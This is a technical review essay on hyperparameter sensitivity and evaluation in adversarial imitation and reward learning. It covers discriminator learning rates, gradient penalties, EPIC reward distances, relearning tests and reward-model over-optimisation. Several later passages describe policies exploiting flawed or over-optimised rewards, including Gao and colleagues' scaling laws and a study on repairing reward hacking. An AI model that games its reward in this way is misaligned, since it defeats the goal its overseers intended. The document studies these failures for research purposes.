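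Between the rounds, Orsini and colleagues removed several options, including one of the four algorithms, one of the four reward formulas, the smallest critics and the most extreme discount factors. The table gives the agents' scores at the end of training.

| Task | 90th percentile, first round | 90th percentile, second round | 99th percentile, first round | 99th percentile, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
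| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Door, synthetic demonstrations | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

On Ant, the 90th percentile rose fivefold from the first round to the second, while the 99th rose by about a sixth. Adversarial imitation therefore looks extremely sensitive to hyperparameters on this task in the first round and fairly insensitive in the second, mostly because the two rounds searched different options.

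### The learning rate at the bottom of the range

Pruning kept all six discriminator learning rates, which ranged from 1e-6 to 3e-4. How much the rate mattered depended on the regulariser. With gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or mixup, performance was not very sensitive to the rate. Performance improved a great deal at lower rates with no regulariser, with an entropy bonus (which discourages confident outputs), and with PUGAIL (a loss that assumes some of the policy's behaviour is already as good as the expert's). For these three options the best rate was 1e-6, which is 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude below the best rates for the policy.

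Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate acts as a regulariser when nothing constrains the network itself. This is plausible because their optimiser, Adam, limits each parameter's movement per update to roughly the learning rate. Over a million updates, a parameter can move by roughly 1 at a rate of 1e-6 and by roughly 300 at 3e-4. At the lower rate, the discriminator will therefore take a long time to memorise 11 demonstrations.

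The rate of 1e-6 was also the lowest on the list. When the best value is at the edge of a search range, a better one may lie beyond it, so Orsini and colleagues ran a further sweep with smaller rates. Those did no better. This result makes the evidence for 1e-6 much stronger, but only for the training length they used, a fixed number of environment steps that they did not search over. A lower rate might catch up in a longer run, because more updates could make up for each one being smaller.

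The interaction also complicates the ranking of regularisers. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix to limit how sharply the network's output can change, performed best overall, with gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. Using no regulariser did worse, partly because the search drew all six learning rates equally often. A random search of 13 configurations would include 1e-6 only about twice, and those two draws would also need suitable values for the other hyperparameters. A regulariser that works at any learning rate has an advantage in such a search even if its best result is no better.

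Each regulariser's own settings could have caused the same problem, so Orsini and colleagues repeated the comparison using the best settings for each one, and the ranking stayed the same. They also found that on Ant the regulariser's effect depended strongly on whether they normalised the discriminator's inputs.

### Batch size and the number of updates

For batch size, the relevant interaction is with the replay ratio, the average number of times the program trains on each stored transition. Dividing the replay ratio by the batch size gives the number of batches per environment step:

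| Batch size | Replay ratio | Batches per environment step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | 4 |
| 256 | 256 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

In a third experiment, Orsini and colleagues varied batch size and replay ratio from 64 to 1,024, with 7,991 configurations per task. At a fixed replay ratio, smaller batches did better overall. Their noisier gradients may not explain this, because in the first three rows of the table the smaller batches also come with more updates. For most batch sizes, the best replay ratio was equal to the batch size, which means one batch per environment step. At that pace, performance hardly depended on batch size.

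An agent collects new data as it trains, so an experimenter can change the batch size and hold the number of updates constant without cutting the run short. This separates the effect of batch size from the effect of the number of updates, which are linked when the set of comparisons is fixed. For the same number of updates, training with batches of 1,024 uses 16 times as much data as training with batches of 64 and gives about the same result, which is a good reason to prefer small batches when computing time is scarce.

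One setting controlled the batch size for all the networks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator's batch size. Orsini and colleagues varied the number of discriminator updates separately, and two per policy update helped slightly on the hand tasks.

### Whether a gradient penalty is necessary

The study by Orsini and colleagues overturned an earlier conclusion about gradient penalties. Blondé and colleagues had argued that adversarial imitation from replayed experience needs a reward that changes smoothly. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant. A function f is k-Lipschitz if

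$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le k\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for all pairs of inputs, so that its output never changes more than k times as fast as its input. To encourage this, they added a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\left(\lVert \nabla D(s,a) \rVert - k\right)^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and k is the target size of the gradient. They argue theoretically that if small changes in state or action can produce large jumps in reward, these variations can compound over future steps until the critic's target varies too sharply to fit. In their experiments, leaving the discriminator unconstrained gave the worst results of the options compared. They concluded that, "in our consumer-grade, computationally affordable hardware setting", the constraint was necessary for the method "to even learn anything".

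Orsini and colleagues tested the same idea by taking the best value of each setting from their second round and swapping the regularisers. For each regulariser and task, they retuned the discriminator's learning rate and observation normalisation, then averaged over 30 seeds. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the agents performed excellently without a regulariser, and adding one improved results little or not at all. Blondé and colleagues had used these four tasks and a pendulum-balancing task, which Orsini and colleagues left out as too easy. Regularisation helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where several regularisers usually performed about equally well.

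Orsini and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the single hyperparameter configuration used in the earlier paper by Blondé and colleagues. That paper included many ablations, but removing one component without retuning the rest can mislead when the component interacts with another setting. Suppose the learning rate in the base configuration suits a discriminator with a gradient penalty. Without the penalty, that rate may be a hundred times too high. The ablation would show that the penalty is necessary at that learning rate, but not that the method still needs it when the learning rate is retuned.

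The two studies differ in other ways, so the learning rate may not explain the whole reversal. Blondé and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Orsini and colleagues' best configuration. The formula above also penalises the gradient of the probability D, while Orsini and colleagues penalised the gradient of the logit, ln D − ln(1 − D). The first gradient is D(1 − D) times the second, and so at most a quarter of its size, which means the same values of λ and k impose different constraints.

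In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the two sets of results are complementary. They argue that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, so the success of these methods is consistent with smoothness being what matters. This is a good answer to the finding that ordinary regularisers can match a gradient penalty. It's less convincing for the agents with no regulariser, unless a low learning rate also keeps the discriminator smooth. That could well be true, but then the gradient penalty would be just one of several ways to keep it smooth.

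Their remark about affordable hardware also deserves weight. Someone who can train only a handful of agents has good reason to add a regulariser that works across the whole range of learning rates, because it needs less tuning. The wide sweep supports that argument and contradicts only the stronger claim that nothing can be learned without the constraint.

### What the policy's score leaves out

Orsini and colleagues scored every agent by the environment's own reward, which someone using imitation learning on a new task would not have. More importantly for reward learning, they scored the policy trained alongside the discriminator and did not test whether the final discriminator was a good reward function.

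A policy can score well even when its learned reward carries little information. In five of the ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or the hand drops the pen, so better behaviour means longer episodes. The reward −ln(1 − D) is always positive, so a policy can collect more of it by prolonging the episode. Orsini and colleagues found that this formula did much better than the others on these tasks, but only when the program gave no reward for the time after an episode ended. When they added an artificial state to represent that time, the advantage disappeared. They concluded that, without the artificial state, much of the learning came from the survival bonus rather than imitation.

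The same measure can also miss the purpose of a design choice. AIRL makes two changes to the discriminator that are meant to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes. Orsini and colleagues found that one change made little difference to performance and the other hurt it, but they acknowledge that this does not test whether the recovered reward transfers.

The best settings also depended on whether the demonstrations were human or synthetic. With human demonstrations, the discriminator did better with a lower learning rate, a smaller network and more regularisation. AIRL's reward formula was best for synthetic demonstrations, while −ln(1 − D) was best for human ones. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because, with a perfect discriminator, AIRL's formula minimises a divergence that becomes infinite if the policy visits a single state the expert never visits, while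 the other formula minimises a divergence with a finite maximum. The human operators could stop when they judged the task complete, but the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them perfectly.

Only two tasks had human demonstrations, and the scores on them are hard to interpret. The best final score on the human hammer task was 5.55 times the demonstrator's level, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations were failures. A policy with that score hammers well, but the score doesn't measure how closely it imitated the demonstrator.

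### Claims of robustness in newer methods

Several groups have tried to reduce the instability by changing the method. An early example, *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), learns a reward that stays fixed after training. It repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, estimates the ratio of how often the expert and the policy visit each state, and adjusts the reward to bring the two frequencies closer. When the expert data consist of recorded states, a discriminator estimates this ratio, so its settings still matter, although its output no longer serves directly as the reward. Ni and colleagues tested the learned reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch.

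Ni and colleagues reported that a rival method, f-MAX-RKL, was "extremely sensitive to hyperparameter settings". The remark applies only to the original implementation of that method, not to adversarial imitation in general. They also found that AIRL performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning", but its hyperparameters may not have been the problem. AIRL originally used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which they replaced with soft actor-critic to make the comparison fair. Orsini and colleagues later found that one of AIRL's changes to the discriminator, which subtracts the log-probability of the action under the current policy, works badly with soft actor-critic. If the reimplementation kept that change, tuning the learning rate might not have fixed the poor performance.

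Ni and colleagues varied the amount of data, using 1, 4 and 16 expert trajectories, and found that one version of f-IRL was less sensitive to this on Ant than the competing methods. This result supports a claim about scarce demonstrations, but it is not evidence about sensitivity to learning rates or batch sizes.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, dealt with the size of the reward update directly. Their method, PIRO, tries to make the expert's behaviour more likely under the policy that the reward produces. Write J(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward r, plus a bonus for varied actions. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour is

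$$\ell(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_\theta, r_\theta)$$

where π_E is the expert's policy and π_θ is the best policy for the reward with parameters θ. Every change to θ changes π_θ, and finding the new π_θ takes a full round of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues therefore substitute the best policy for the previous reward:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_\theta)$$

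At the previous parameters, the likelihood and the approximation that uses the old policy have the same value and slope, so a small enough step that increases the approximation also increases the likelihood. After a large step, the old policy no longer approximates the new one well and the likelihood can fall, which makes the reward's learning rate hard to choose. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how much the reward can change if the likelihood is to be certain to improve.

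The guarantee assumes that the best policy for each reward is calculated exactly. PIRO only approximates it, using adaptive step sizes and limited policy training. The policy's learning rate, batch size and training length determine how good the approximation is, so part of the sensitivity may have moved from the reward learner to the policy learner. The theorem also guarantees only that each update within a run improves on the last, so two configurations could both improve steadily and still end with different rewards.

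Yang Chen, the first author of that paper, also led a project that removes the loop altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, start with a diffusion policy, a network that generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. When fitted to demonstrations, this network indicates which small changes would make an action more like the expert's. Their method, LFIRL, then proceeds in order:

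1. It fits a function Q(s, a), the long-term value of an action, whose slopes match those directions, and a function V(s), the value of a state.
2. It estimates an offset for each state, because slopes with respect to actions can't determine how much better one state is than another.
3. It calculates the reward as the value of the action minus the discounted value of the next state, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and trains a network to predict it.

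Each stage trains on the frozen results of the stages before it. A bad learning rate in the third stage can spoil the reward network, but it can't change the data for the first stage. A researcher could therefore tune the stages in order, although errors in earlier stages still affect later ones.

LFIRL's evaluation also tests more directly whether a method recovers the reward. Chen and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones on the same states and actions. Averaged over six tasks, the rank correlation was 0.85 for LFIRL, 0.76 for the next best method and 0.74 for AIRL. They used five random runs per method and gave all methods the same budget of environment steps. These results support LFIRL at that budget, but don't show how the other methods would do with longer training.

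Chen and colleagues tested what LFIRL depends on by changing one thing at a time. Removing the offset made results worse on all the tasks they tried, and cutting the demonstrations to a half or a quarter generally did too. Replacing the diffusion model with flow matching, another way of generating actions from noise, gave weaker rewards after the same number of training epochs. They suggest that flow matching may be more sensitive to the training budget. If so, the comparison partly reflects the number of epochs they chose.

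Experiments like these show how much each change matters around one base configuration. With four settings and five values for each, changing one setting at a time covers 17 of the 625 possible combinations. This approach would miss an interaction like the one between the regulariser and the discriminator's learning rate, where removing the regulariser does harm at a high learning rate but almost none at a low one.

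## How the choice of test changes the apparent sensitivity

A sensitivity test can also miss the effect of a setting because it measures the wrong quantity. Orsini and colleagues evaluated the policy trained alongside the discriminator, Malik and colleagues measured accuracy on a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues correlated learned rewards with true ones. The same change in learning rate or training length could greatly affect one of these measures and barely change another. A claim that results are insensitive to a setting is therefore of little use unless it specifies which measure stayed the same.

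Researchers mostly use five measures, and each one tests the learned reward on different inputs.

| Measure | What the researcher does | Inputs that test the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparison accuracy | Checks how often the reward orders new pairs as the labeller did | Pairs similar to the training pairs |
| Distance between reward functions | Compares learned and true rewards on the same transitions | Whatever transitions the researcher picks |
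| Return of the co-trained policy | Grades the policy that trained while the reward was still changing | States that this policy visits |
| Return after relearning | Freezes the reward, trains a new policy from scratch and grades it | Everything the new policy visits, from its first random actions on |
| True reward as optimisation continues | Grades the policy repeatedly as it moves away from its starting point | Outputs with higher and higher scores |

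### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy is an average over typical outputs. A policy in training moves away from typical outputs towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model works well except that it gives an enormous score to one bad response in every thousand. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But someone who samples 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will get a bad response 1.6% of the time, and with 1,000 samples this rises to 63%.

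In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, so held-out data can reveal the problem. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score doesn't quite match the intended goal.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how well held-out comparisons predict the result of optimisation. They treated the scores of Ouyang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They expected two reward models with equal validation loss to be equally robust to optimisation,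 whatever their size and amount of training data. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gave only weak evidence for this.

Gao and colleagues also ran a check that bears on the dispute about epochs. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and they wondered whether the models had had too few updates. Training for four epochs instead of one produced "no change in gold score whatsoever" (the gold score is their name for the true reward), while training for one epoch on four times as much data worked much better. So in their setup, the reward models lacked data rather than updates. This makes it more likely that the smallest dataset of Aouad and colleagues, 600 comparisons in a single update, also held too little information, although one update is an extreme case.

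Gao and colleagues evaluated their reward models by the true reward and found them insensitive to training length between one and four epochs. Ouyang and colleagues measured validation loss and found extra epochs harmful. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, but the labels may also contribute. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher true reward as preferred, so their data contained no contradictory labels for a network to memorise.

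### Distance between reward functions

A more direct test compares the learned reward with the true one, but comparing their raw values can mislead. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent gets 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. Because the agent covers the block on arrival, the network learned to output 1 when it found no goal block in the image and 0 when it found one. In a new grid world with two goal blocks, its output fell to about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Nearly all these values were wrong, but new policies trained on them earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

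A useful distance should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering some states and an equal charge for leaving them:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and Φ can be any function of the state. Over a long episode the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't change.

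Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a distance that ignores all three changes. They named it the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, and it has three steps:

1. Remove the shaping. Write μ(s) for the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random, and μ̄ for the average of μ(s) over random states. EPIC replaces each reward with

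$$R(s,a,s') - \mu(s) + \gamma\,\mu(s') - \gamma\,\bar{\mu}$$

If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s, it lowers μ(s) by the same amount, and subtracting μ(s) cancels the change. The other terms cancel the corresponding changes for the next state and any constant shift.

2. Normalise the scale. EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which does not change when either reward is multiplied by a positive number.

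3. Compare over a chosen distribution. The researcher picks a coverage distribution, a source of transitions such as the behaviour of a random policy, and calculates ρ on transitions from it. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71 and opposite rewards 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

The coverage distribution is a setting of the test. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results across a range of distributions, while two simpler distances varied much more. But step 1 also pairs states at random, including states that could never follow one another in the environment. Gleave and colleagues wanted to include these transitions because they might be possible in a different environment, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests a learned reward outside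 its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. A hyperparameter that changed the reward only on these impossible transitions would change the EPIC distance without affecting any policy in the original environment.

EPIC does come with a guarantee. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward, the return it loses under the true reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,c\,\lVert R \rVert\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

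where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. The factor c is at least 1, and it grows if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The loss therefore shrinks to nothing as D approaches 0, but at moderate distances the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and rewards that are all either 1 or −1, a distance of 0.2 allows a loss of 320, although no policy could lose more than 200. *STARC* (2023), which proposes an alternative family of distances, proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound". Roughly, a small distance does not guarantee that the loss is small relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns.

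A large distance does not always lower the return either. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so every policy earns the same return, even one trained on a completely wrong reward.

### Policies that learn with the reward and after it

Most studies evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring the policy's behaviour. A good reward scores badly if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it. A bad reward can also score well, as Gleave and colleagues show with a three-state example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A and earns a perfect return, so the mistake has no effect until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

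Evaluating the co-trained policy is a particularly lenient test of the final reward function, because the policy learned its behaviour from a long series of earlier versions, each fitted to comparisons of what the policy was doing at the time. Relearning removes this help by freezing the final reward function and training a new policy on it from random initial parameters. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward function fails this test, the method is really a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward function as a training aid.

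McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The true reward depends on the robot's forward speed, minus a penalty for large joint movements, and a program used this reward to answer 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million environment steps in total, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five new policies on each resulting reward function, using the same algorithm and settings as for the original policy.

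A larger budget gave better co-trained policies and worse relearned ones. A researcher who tuned the budget on the co-trained policy's return would pick 8 million steps, and one who tuned it on relearning would pick 1 million. The 50 relearned policies at each budget share ten reward functions, so they amount to fewer than 50 independent tests, but the opposite trends are still clear.

McKinney and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. They plotted the true reward of the clips in one dataset from each of these two budgets. At 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good running, but at 8 million nearly all showed good running. The reward model trained at 8 million steps may therefore have overfitted to the difference between good and very good running, with little data on how to get from bad to good. A new policy starts out bad, so it would get poor guidance early in training.

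The paper's introduction states more firmly that relearning failures can become more severe as the data concentrate on high rewards. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because changing the budget changed everything about the policy's behaviour at once. A direct test would take the data from an 8-million-step run, replace some of the comparisons with clips from early in training, and refit the reward. If relearning then worked, the evidence for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

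If the hypothesis is right, the reward could rank the best behaviour highest but give an untrained policy no guidance towards it. The EPIC distance could then be small when the coverage distribution comes from expert behaviour and large when it comes from random behaviour.

### Two grid worlds

The two policy tests gave conflicting results again when McKinney and colleagues varied the reward model's design. In a 20 × 20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. They compared a single reward network with an ensemble of five, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons, and used the ensemble's average as the reward.

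The co-trained policies did about equally well whether the ensemble had one network or five. With one network, some relearned policies did much better than the co-trained ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With five networks, every relearned policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. Measuring only the co-trained policies would make ensemble size seem unimportant.

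Since the co-trained policies spent most of their time inside, the comparisons contained little information about the outside half. A single network sometimes gave states there very high rewards by mistake, and a new policy could learn to seek those states. Averaging several networks reduces these errors. If five networks made independent errors of equal size, their average would have a typical error about 45% as large, and an outside state would be less likely to exceed the real reward inside. McKinney and colleagues observed this pattern in the learned rewards. They also calculated the relearned policies almost exactly, without reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen policy learning rate can't explain the failures.

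The HalfCheetah result did not recur in their second grid world, where the agent starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and gets a reward of 10 for reaching another corner. At first, more policy training during reward learning improved both the co-trained and the relearned policies, but further training made little difference to either. The relearned policies did slightly better than the co-trained ones throughout. But the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps.

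Long training therefore made the reward worse as measured by EPIC, but did no significant harm as measured by relearning. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy in such a simple environment either finds the best behaviour in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, which would rule out the gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah. This is also a conjecture. A larger EPIC distance could also be harmless because the agent has only one goal to find, so many errors elsewhere in the grid don't change the best route.

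### True reward as optimisation continues

Even with relearning, researchers must choose how long to train the new policy. A learned reward may guide training well at first and badly later, and Gao and colleagues measured this change with their artificial true reward. They increased the optimisation either by sampling n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) or by training a policy with PPO. In both cases the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

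They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. With the starting policy's reward set to 0, the true reward under best-of-n was approximately

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

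With curves like these, two reward models can look equally good in a short test and very different in a long one. The table applies the best-of-n formula to two invented configurations, the first with α = 1.2 and β = 0.3 and the second with α = 1 and β = 0.15. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence | True reward, first configuration | True reward, second configuration |
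|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.79 | 1.66 |

Someone who stopped at n = 16 would report that the choice between these configurations made no difference, but at n = 60,000 the second has twice the true reward of the first. The second configuration's true reward peaks at a divergence of about 11, beyond the end of the table, so someone who tested only that configuration over the table's range would not see a decline. They could report that the true reward had not fallen by n = 60,000, but not that over-optimisation was absent.

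Policy training length is therefore a tested range like any other, and any claim should state its upper end. Lambert describes an experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a policy on the first model's scores. At about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second, so a run of 100,000 samples would not have revealed the problem.

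Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain a decline. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of a response with score x is then

$$x \cdot \frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, the expected true reward rises by only half of any increase in score, but it always rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall in true reward must come from another kind of noise or some other mechanism. One cause could be spuriously high rewards in places without data, as in the grid world with the wall.

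PPO needed much more divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and more before the true reward fell. Divergence is therefore not a common scale for all methods, and a stopping point from best-of-n can't simply be applied to PPO. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that others could give different trends. In their runs, adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, but they had some evidence that this result was especially sensitive to hyperparameters.

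Methods that fit a language model directly to comparisons, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave a higher true reward and less over-optimisation, but no simple rule for the size of the effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

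$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They derive this from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy that may diverge by only K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and a policy knows nothing about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

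$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$$

because the best of many normal draws rises very slowly with their number. For p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The smaller of the two limits applies, so a study with a tight divergence budget will show hardly any effect from adding data, while in a study with little data, a larger budget will hardly help or may even do harm. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify increasing the divergence by about 2.3.

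The rule predicts how the budget grows more reliably than how large it is, because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget would be 12.6 if p = 1 and 8.0 if p = 0.01.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward and recorded its highest value for any n up to 8,192. Across ten dataset sizes, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward models, a curve in log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

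Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a divergence of 8.0, so the search range for K ended there. If the true reward for a large dataset was still rising at that point, the recorded maximum is a lower bound on the peak. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed language model rather than training a policy, and they name policy training and human labels as what to test next. The results do not yet show how PPO's learning rate or batch size would change the limit.

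### Cutting training short without hiding the problem

Long policy training is expensive, so researchers who have to repeat it many times will want to shorten it. If they shorten it too much, the policy may never become good enough at optimising to exploit a flawed reward, in which case every reward function will look safe.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) checked for this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method starts with a flawed reward written by a person and learns a correction from comparisons, training at least one new policy after every update. They tested it on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, and on a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. To save time, they used smaller PPO batches and fewer training iterations than an earlier study. The final batch sizes ranged from 1,000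 in the grid world to 80,000 in the traffic simulation, with 100 or 150 iterations.

They then confirmed that, with the shorter training, policies that optimised the flawed reward still consistently exploited it, so the flaw is still visible. Policies that optimised the true reward also still reached the best achievable return, or came within one standard deviation of it, so a bad result isn't simply due to undertrained policies. Other studies could easily copy these checks, which together make a low-compute experiment much more convincing.

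The policy's starting point also mattered. In three of the environments, each policy started from a reference policy, such as one trained to copy human decisions. In the tomato grid world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to start from random parameters, because a policy that started from a reference policy did not exploit the flawed reward, leaving no problem to repair.

Their checks covered the original flawed reward and the true one, but a repaired reward could have flaws that take longer to exploit. Citing the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues reported, they therefore also trained new policies on the repaired rewards and continued well past the shortened training length. Over three seeds, the new policies did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations at the original length. With longer training, performance held steady in the traffic simulation,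 improved in the pandemic simulation and eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies on a repaired reward for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for someone who wants a working policy, since it stays within the tested range. It also ties the insulin reward to a particular training length, and a user with a faster learning algorithm could reach the harmful region in fewer steps.

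## Choosing settings when the true reward cannot be observed

Most of these tests need the true reward, which people who use reward learning don't have. If they did, they could train a policy on it directly. Yet researchers often choose hyperparameters by training many agents, scoring each with the benchmark's true reward and keeping the settings that did best, so their results depend on information that the method's users won't have.

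In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) called using the true reward to choose settings a major flaw in how the field evaluates its methods, but the practice has continued. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) scores each configuration by its highest average reward in ten evaluations during training. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work for using the environment's reward to pick a model, yet their main comparison uses "Oracle model selection".

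Such results are still useful as an estimate of what a method could achieve with ideal tuning. They become misleading when one method depends on tuning more than another, because their ranking could reverse for a user who has to choose settings some other way.

### Substitutes for the true reward

Hussenot and colleagues measured how much performance a user would lose by choosing settings without observing the true reward. They trained agents with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning; adversarial imitation, which uses a discriminator; and primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL), which calculates a reward from the distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. Five of the nine tasks used walking or running robots, and four used a simulated hand. Each algorithm had 11 demonstrations per locomotion task and 20 per hand task,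 with five more held out.

For each algorithm and task, they drew 100 configurations for each of five seeds, which comes to 13,500 agents. They scored every agent by the true return and by four kinds of proxy:

| Proxy | How to calculate it | How well it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Mean squared difference between the policy's and the expert's actions in the expert's states | Worse than state divergence, but at least 75% of the expert's return in some cases |
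| State divergence | Wasserstein distance: roughly, how far the policy's states would have to move to match the expert's | Best for all three algorithms |
| Random network distillation | Train a network on expert data to copy a fixed random network, then measure its error on the policy's behaviour | Good on locomotion, worse on hand tasks |
| Imitation return | Sum of the learned rewards over an episode | Poor, and usually worse than action error |

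Hussenot and colleagues then simulated users who could each try only 25 of the 100 configurations. Each user drew their configurations at random, kept the final policy with the best proxy score and received that policy's true return. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each proxy.

With settings selected by true return, all three algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task. On the hand tasks, all three did much worse with settings selected by a proxy. But a user who selected both the algorithm and its settings by state divergence got about the expert's return on average, on both the hand and locomotion tasks.

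Computing the proxies on training rather than held-out demonstrations made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest that training on all the demonstrations might be better. Selecting by action error tended to favour behavioural cloning even when another algorithm was better, probably because cloning minimises that error. A proxy can therefore bias a comparison towards the method that optimises it.

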